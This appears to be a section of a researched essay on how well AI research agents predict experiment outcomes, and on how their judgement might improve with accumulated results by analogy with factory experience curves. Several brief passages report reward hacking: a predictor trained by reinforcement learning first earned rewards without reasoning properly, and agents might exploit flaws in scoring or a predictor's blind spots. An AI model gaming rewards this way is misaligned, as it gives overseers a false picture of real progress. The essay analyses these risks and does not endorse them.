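Unpublished ideas are a better test of the model. Wen and colleagues had 33 usable comparisons from an earlier project, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model got 21 right, or 63.6 per cent. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in 12, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas. If it does, a few cents of computing could sometimes save a person more than two weeks of work.

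Training on past results seems to matter more than model size for predicting which research ideas will succeed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, compiled 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. After training on most of them, a model with eight billion parameters chose correctly 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training.

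### Predicting how much a change will help

An agent with a hundred ideas also needs to know which ones might make a large difference. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight Kaggle contests. They asked for changes that would worsen the score as well as ones that would improve it, then ran them all. Five models predicted the results from the code and a description of each change, and 269 of the changes gave usable data.

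| Model | Share of variation explained | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% |

Opus 5.5 was about as accurate as the imagined predictor that replaced 16 runs with one. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's favourite out of 100 ideas would be only about as good as the best of three chosen at random. Accuracy also varied widely between contests. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 per cent of the variation in the contest to classify toxic comments but only 39 per cent in the one to identify dog breeds.

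All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 standard deviations. This is acceptable if an agent only needs to rank its ideas, but it may make the agent too cautious when deciding whether any of them justifies an expensive run.

Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the variation was noise that no predictor could explain. The models' true skill may therefore be higher than these figures suggest. However, each run lasted at most 15 minutes, and none trained a large language model.

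### Moving on without waiting

An agent that uses predictions only to choose its next experiment still has to wait for the result. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent skip some of that waiting. It uses a model with four billion parameters, trained on about 500,000 programs that agents had already run on 17 Kaggle tasks. Given a new program, the model predicts everything the computer would print, including error messages, training logs and the final score, and gives its confidence in the prediction. If confidence is high, the agent revises the program straight away, using the predicted output as if it were real.

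The predictor's output matched the real output for 77.9 per cent of new programs, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best general-purpose language model tested. Ko and colleagues then gave agents 12 hours per task, with and without the predictor.

| Agent | Average standing (percentage of entrants beaten) | Hours spent on real runs |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 45.4 | 9.9 |
| Predictor chooses what to run | 47.1 to 52.1 | 7.8 to 8.9 |
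| Predictor also replaces some runs | 48.3 to 55.4 | 4.8 to 6.2 |

The ranges cover five ways of using the predictions. Skipping the runs with confident predictions saved 30 to 40 per cent of the running time without a clear loss of quality. The differences in standing are less certain, because the standard errors are as large as 5.7 points.

These savings reduce the number of real experiments that have to follow one another. If an agent can skip 40 per cent of its waiting, it gets through about 1.7 times as many steps in the same time. For a tenfold gain, it would have to skip 90 per cent, and mistakes would build up. The chance that nine predictions in a row are all correct is 11 per cent at 77.9 per cent accuracy and 63 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy. An agent can improve these odds by skipping only the runs it is most sure about, but those are often the ones it would have learned least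 from.

### Learning to predict from earlier experiments

In the largest of these studies, *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether records of past experiments improve predictions about new ones. They assembled 2,653 records from nine research settings. The experiments covered training small language models from scratch, improving existing ones, and making a model run faster. They had used 171,862 hours on H100 chips, worth about $516,000 at the study's assumed rate of $3 an hour.

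Each record describes the starting point, the change and its effect. Wang and colleagues placed the records in the prompt of a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, and asked it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Research setting | Records in the prompt | Rank correlation without records | With records |
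|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 100-million-parameter model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Running a model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The result for code is encouraging for research where each experiment takes a lot of compute. The code experiments took about 400 chip-hours on average, and only 34 of them were enough to improve the predictions noticeably.

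Records from other settings helped too, though less. Wang and colleagues took five settings in which they had trained ordinary language models from scratch. For each one, they gave the predictor 244 records from the other four and none from the setting itself. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. It rose in all five settings, but in two the gain was small enough to be chance. This somewhat supports Davidson's view that experience carries over, at least between similar small models.

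Better rankings led to better choices. Wang and colleagues had the model pick three changes out of 16 and measured its regret, here the gap between the best of the 16 and the best of the three. Records from the same setting cut regret by an average of 58 per cent, and records from other settings cut it by 52 per cent. But the amounts were small. With records from other settings, average regret fell from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte, a form of the loss, while retraining the same starting model with new random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006. The records therefore help on average, but random variation could easily outweigh their benefit in a single choice.

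They also simulated a longer search of eight rounds, each with 16 new ideas and three experiments. Starting with 244 records from the same setting made the best improvement found 15.8 per cent larger, and starting with records from elsewhere made it 11.6 per cent larger. Collecting the records took ten times as many experiments as the search. A laboratory would be unlikely to run that many just for this purpose, but most already have old results they could use.

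On the 100-million-parameter model, records helped far more than longer reasoning. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the weakest one with records did better than the strongest one without. Bansal and colleagues, whose models had no records, found a larger benefit from reasoning, which raised the share of variation that Opus 5.5 explained from 35 to 49 per cent. The comparison between records and reasoning comes from only one experimental setup, so it may not hold elsewhere.

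Zhao and colleagues found something similar with partial runs. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three related runs cut its error by 39 per cent. Letting models run code and search the literature helped little. FT-PFN, a numerical predictor, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when given the same three runs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the records of related runs, whichever predictor uses them.

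Predictions were also cheap. Scoring 16 ideas cost about $6.30, or 5 per cent of the $127 cost of a typical experiment in the collection. At those prices, an agent could score 100 ideas for about $40 and would save about $1,900 by avoiding 15 experiments.

### When old results mislead

Records can also make predictions worse. In Wang and colleagues' study, one change applied a variant of the Muon training algorithm to the small model Nanochat. A simple predictor looked up the most similar past changes, most of which had helped other models, and forecast an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The change made Nanochat worse by 0.036. Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, so there was presumably no such gain left to make. Opus 5, without any records, forecast that the change would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

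The simple predictor matched records by the change but ignored the starting point. Across all the Nanochat changes, its rankings were slightly worse than random, while access to records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. So a language model can often identify when an old result applies. But the model made its correct Muon forecast without records, so that forecast doesn't show that it would have been correct with misleading ones.

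As a laboratory improves its baseline, more of its old records will become misleading, so a predictor that relies on them will go out of date, much as Sourbut says taste does.

Predictors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues had left out of training, MLE-World's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 53.3 per cent, despite having half a million past runs to learn from. That was still better than the best general-purpose model's 42.1 per cent, but too low for an agent to rely on it to replace experiments. If AI systems invented a successor to the Transformer, the predictor would have hardly any relevant records, so Davidson's paradigm tax would apply to it too.

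Filtering experiments by their predicted results may also discard the most valuable surprises. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the model simple in the dog-breed program, though it expected the change to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.3 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.0. An agent that trusted either model would have skipped the experiment and not learned that both were wrong.

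To guard against this, Ko and colleagues added a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score, as in Bayesian optimisation. The agents' average standing was 45.4 with the bonus, compared with 38.6 when they always took the highest prediction. However, the bonus reduces the saving, because the agent runs some experiments it would otherwise have skipped.

### When a search finds the predictor's mistakes

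An agent that picks the highest of many predictions will tend to pick one that is too high. Suppose a predictor's errors are as large as the real differences between ideas, so that it accounts for half of the variation. Out of 100 ideas, the one with the highest prediction will look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average but turn out to be only 1.8 better. The agent still gains from the search, as long as it doesn't believe the predicted score.

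Rare blind spots are more dangerous, and the danger grows with the number of copies because together they score more ideas. If the predictor scores one ordinary idea in 10,000 higher than any real improvement, an agent that scores 100 ideas has a 1 per cent chance of coming across such an idea, and an agent that scores 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A thousand copies that score a million ideas between them are almost certain to find one, and the idea they rank highest will then be no better than an ordinary one.

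Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using their predictor to reward models that generate research ideas. A model trained this way would learn to propose ideas that the predictor scores highly, including ones it overrates. Mule and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used reinforcement learning to train the predictor itself. At first the model learned to get rewards without reasoning properly about the ideas, so they first had to train it on worked examples.

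None of these studies measured how badly an intensive search could exploit an outcome predictor's errors. Ko and colleagues warn that wrong predictions can misdirect a search, and their agents always run any program whose predicted score is a new best. This check keeps an overrated program from becoming the final answer, but the agent has to wait for the run to finish.

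## How fast judgement improves with accumulated experiments

A predictor usually ranks new ideas better with data from hundreds of past experiments than with none. To forecast how good a research agent's judgement could become, we also need to know how much the next thousand results would improve it. Economists have studied a similar question in factories since the 1930s by tracking how costs fall as a firm makes more of the same product.

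### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. He later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War and reputedly used his own formula to forecast costs, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* The relation is now called the experience curve:

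**y = a·x^(−b)**

For a factory, x is the number of units built so far, y is the cost of the next one, a is the cost of the first, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. For a researcher, x could be the number of experimental results they have seen, and y the rate at which they misjudge new ideas.

If b is 0.32, each doubling of experience removes 20 per cent of the error. Going from 1,000 results to 2,000 therefore cuts the error by the same percentage as going from 100,000 to 200,000. A hundred times the experience is 6.6 doublings, which leaves 23 per cent of the error. Halving the error takes 8.6 times the experience, and cutting it to a tenth takes almost 1,300 times as much.

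So a large advantage in experience gives a much smaller advantage in judgement. The imagined copies that collected 36.5 careers' worth of results in a year would still make about 31 per cent as many mistakes as the human researcher, even if they learned as much from each result as she did.

On this curve, a steady flow of results also becomes less valuable over time. The table compares a laboratory that gets 1,000 results a month with one whose total doubles every three months. It uses the same 20 per cent curve and sets the error after three months to 100.

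| Months | Results at a steady flow | Error | Results when the total doubles | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 80 | 6,000 | 80 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 64 | 24,000 | 51 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 51 | 384,000 | 21 |
| 48 | 48,000 | 41 | 98 million | 3.5 |

The first laboratory takes two years (months 24 to 48) to make the same percentage improvement it made between months 3 and 6. The second keeps up its early pace only by running an enormous number of experiments.

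Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) brought learning from experience into the theory of economic growth. Arrow argued that people soon stop learning much from repeating the same task and need new problems to keep improving. He therefore measured experience by total investment in new machines, since each new machine changes the conditions of work. This is a reason to measure a research agent's experience by the number of informative outcomes rather than the number of runs.

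### Experience or the passage of time

A good fit to the experience curve doesn't prove that experience caused the improvement. A laboratory's error might fall by 12 per cent a year only because it keeps buying better AI models, while its total number of results grows by 50 per cent a year. A graph of its error against that total would show a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling, even though the results didn't contribute to the improvement.

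This happens whenever both quantities change exponentially. If the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−mt) and experience grows in proportion to e^(gt), where t is time, then removing t from the two equations gives an experience curve with

**b = m ÷ g**

Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked it against yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of b clustered tightly around m ÷ g.

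Nagy and colleagues also hid the later years of each series and forecast them from the earlier ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage a year, did almost as well. A formula that included both experience and time fitted the past closely but forecast so poorly that they dropped it. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again had only a slight advantage. The two laws' forecast errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

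Nagy and colleagues found that forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. So it would be unwise to apply a value of b from aircraft or computer chips to research taste.

Lafond and colleagues used US military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of experience from those of time. Military needs largely determined how many weapons the country built, whatever they cost. Output rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell, so experience and time did not move together as they usually do. They collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data on more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract.

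Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience with the product and to a general trend over time. For example, Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. The effect of experience varied widely, and the costs of some products hardly responded to it. Lafond and colleagues can't tell whether workers learned by building the products or whether firms did more research on the products they built most.

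If other causes produced half of an apparent 20 per cent improvement in research judgement per doubling of experience, b would be 0.16 instead of 0.32. A hundred times the experience would then reduce the error to 48 per cent of its original level, instead of 23 per cent. Laboratories' experiments, chips and models have all grown or improved together, so anyone who plots an agent's judgement against its laboratory's past output will have difficulty separating the effect of experience from that of better chips and models.

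### What factories forget

The basic curve assumes that a firm never loses what it has learned. Benkard (2000) tested this in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the labour Lockheed needed to build each of its L-1011 TriStar airliners. Hours per aircraft fell at first but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. The basic curve can't produce that pattern, because the number of aircraft built so far never goes down. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience each month, or 39 per cent a year.

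Estimates for wartime shipyards are much less settled. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships. They estimated that a yard lost about 25 per cent of its experience each month, which would leave it with only 3 per cent after a year without production. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting.

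Researchers had probably overestimated the learning as well. Labour productivity on the Liberty ships rose by an average of 40 per cent a year for three years. According to course material from the University of Houston, the first ships in each yard took more than six months to build, and by late 1943 yards needed only 30 days. Economists long credited these gains to learning by doing. But when Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added data on the yards' equipment, the estimated rate of learning changed considerably. Lafond and colleagues summarise the result as showing that most of the gain came from more equipment. Thompson also found that part of the gain came from building worse ships.

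Research agents could produce a misleading curve, because their results may improve without the agents getting better at judging new ideas. Their owner may give them more chips for each experiment, or they may have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Learning from other people's work

Pooling helps most if the copies learn nearly as much from one another's experiments as from their own. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, studied this in the wartime shipyards, using data on 57 types of ship. They found that the gains from building other types of ship and from other yards' work, which economists call spillovers, accounted for a good part of the rise in productivity, perhaps a larger part than each yard's own practice on a given type.

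Yet Thornton and Thompson found that yards learned little from each other's work. They measured this with Spence's theta, the value of a unit of somebody else's experience compared with a unit of one's own. Theta is 1 if a yard learns as much from another yard's ship as from its own, and 0 if it learns nothing from the other yard's ship.

The two findings are compatible, partly because a yard can learn a little from many others. In a group of n yards that have each built the same number of ships,

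**effective experience = own experience × (1 + (n − 1) × theta)**

The Houston material covers 16 yards that built Liberty ships. If theta were 0.1, a made-up value, each yard's total experience would be 2.5 times what it gained itself, and 60 per cent of that total would come from the other yards.

The same formula helps with Davidson and Sourbut's disagreement about how much human colleagues learn from one another. If a thousand human researchers have a theta of 0.1, each draws on about 101 times their own experience. A thousand copies with a theta of 1 each draw on 1,000 times their own, about ten times as much as the humans. On the 20 per cent curve, the copies' error would be roughly half the humans'.

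Evidence from other industries is mixed on how much firms learn from one another. Lafond and colleagues cite one study that found only mild learning between shipyards, and another that found strong learning between computer memory chip firms in different countries. Unlike AI copies owned by one developer, firms usually have reasons to keep secrets from one another.

The speed of learning also depends on how work is organised. Lafond and colleagues mention a 1945 study in which the pace of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard. This suggests that good management helped some yards learn faster from similar work. Agents that use the same language model may likewise learn at different rates, depending on how their developers arrange for them to share results.

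### Knowledge that stays in the plant

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Levitt, List and Syverson followed a car plant as it began making new models, using records of the defects in individual cars and the production steps where they occurred. Defects per car fell by about two-thirds in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started later, its defect rate was close to the first shift's at that point, even though the new workers had little experience building the car.

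Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers played an important part in acquiring the knowledge, but that most of it ended up in the plant's equipment and procedures rather than with the workers themselves. For instance, if a door panel kept getting scratched, engineers could pad the tool that scratched it, and every later worker would benefit without hearing about the problem.

A research laboratory can keep some lessons this way. If an agent finds that a certain learning rate makes training unstable, it can change the default setting or add an automatic warning, and new copies will avoid the problem from the start. ENPIRE's robotics agents similarly passed on their methods in a written summary.

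But judgement about unfamiliar ideas is harder to build into a tool, because a new copy of a research agent may have to choose between experiments that nobody has tried, whereas the second shift built the same car as the first.

### Does research taste follow such a curve?

There is some reason to expect a similar shape, because psychologists have found that individuals follow a "power law of practice" in tasks as different as rolling cigars and reading upside-down text. The psychologists controlled how much people practised, so they could be more confident that practice caused the improvement.

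The studies of outcome predictors described earlier don't provide a value of b. Wang and colleagues found that language models ranked new changes much better with past records, but their averages compare only having records with having none. Two points aren't enough to tell whether the gain came from the first 20 records or grew steadily up to the last. The records also came from different research settings, so comparing a setting with 34 records to one with 536 would mix the effect of experience with differences in how hard the outcomes were to predict.

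The results from the phone-packing robots are closer to a measured curve. When Yu and colleagues increased the fleet from 8 robots to 64 while keeping the hours per robot the same, failures fell from 35 to 6 per 120 trials, or by about 44 per cent for each doubling of experience. However, the larger fleets also had more chips for training, and the smallest fleets did worse than a model with no practice. The robots also repeated a single task, so their failure rate is a doubtful guide to research taste.

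An agent's success rate during a project doesn't show how fast its judgement improves either. In one stretch of Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition project, only six of 29 proposals helped, even though the agent had seen many results by then. Its judgement may have improved while the remaining improvements became harder to find. To measure judgement separately, researchers need to test the agent on a fixed set of choices.

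Researchers could use old experiments to measure how fast judgement improves. They would hide 200 results and ask the same language model to predict them after showing it 0, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 other results, then repeat the test with different selections. This would vary experience while holding the date, the model and the difficulty constant, which isn't possible with ordinary factory records. A second version could keep the number of records at 100 and vary their age, to measure how quickly old experience loses its value.

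The curve would probably flatten above zero, because chance affects experimental results. If an agent picks the worse of two ideas 40 per cent of the time, and noise makes 10 points of that unavoidable, only the other 30 points can shrink. On the 20 per cent curve, a hundred times the experience would then bring the error down to about 17 per cent, rather than 9. Some areas of research may also have a smaller b. Lafond and colleagues cite a theory that trial and error works more slowly on complex designs, because an improvement to one part requires matching changes in others. That could apply to training a frontier model, where data, model design and training algorithm all affect one another.

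Some forecasts depend on an assumption about how fast taste improves. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, better taste means getting more value from each experiment. Its forecasters expect taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. Taste alone could cause one if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. One objection is that the model seems to tie taste to effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and leaves out experiment throughput. Researchers whose agents write the code can run more experiments, get feedback sooner and perhaps develop taste faster. The objection is somewhat weaker once a shortage of chips for experiments becomes the main limit, as the forecasters expect after AI has automated coding.

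### Old experience at a moving frontier

A laboratory can prevent a lot of forgetting by keeping good records, and copies of an AI system don't retire and take their experience with them. But results still go out of date when the models they describe are replaced. Even in manufacturing, experience carries over unevenly. Lafond and colleagues cite research on seven models of memory chip in which experience with an earlier generation helped with only two.

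A simple formula for Sourbut's idea of taste as a capital stock has useful experience, E, losing a share d each month while f new results come in:

**E next month = (1 − d) × E + f**

The stock levels off at f ÷ d, so a steady flow of results eventually stops improving judgement, whereas on the basic curve the gains shrink but never stop.

The first row of the table is invented, and the other two use the Lockheed and early Liberty yard estimates. Those estimates are of forgetting in factories, so they show only what similar rates would mean for research. The last column assumes that a result starts to age when the researcher designs the experiment.

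| Loss per month | Useful stock, in months of results | Time to reach 90% of it | Value left when a three-month run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 19 years | 97% |
| 4% | 25 | 4.7 years | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 8 months | 42% |

Depreciation lets copies catch up with an experienced person sooner. Suppose a group of copies sees ten times as many results a month as a human researcher with a 40-year career behind her. If experience never lost value, the copies would need four years to match her. If it loses 4 per cent of its value a month, the same formula shows that her career is equivalent to only about 25 months of fresh results, and the copies match her in under three months. They would eventually have ten times her useful stock, which on the 20 per cent curve means about half her error.

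AI researchers who pool results won't keep the full advantage if their own work makes the field move faster. If pooling gives a laboratory 100 times as many results, but the resulting progress raises the share that becomes outdated each month from 1 to 10 per cent, its stock of useful results grows only tenfold. Its error then falls to 48 per cent of the old level, instead of the 23 per cent it would reach if the monthly loss had stayed at 1 per cent.

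A single rate of loss is too simple. A setting that suits one network may be useless for the next, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found with mixup, while a habit of distrusting small gains can stay useful for a whole career. The loss may also come all at once, for example when researchers replace the Transformer with a different design. A laboratory whose copies had mostly learned which settings work would then lose far more than one whose copies had learned how to test unfamiliar methods.

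Long experiments lose the largest share of their value when the field speeds up. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month run would span as much change as 30 months do now. If results lose 4 per cent of their value a month at today's pace, the run's result would arrive with 29 per cent of its value after the speed-up, compared with 88 per cent now. To make up for that loss, the copies would have to run three times as many of these experiments or get the answer sooner.
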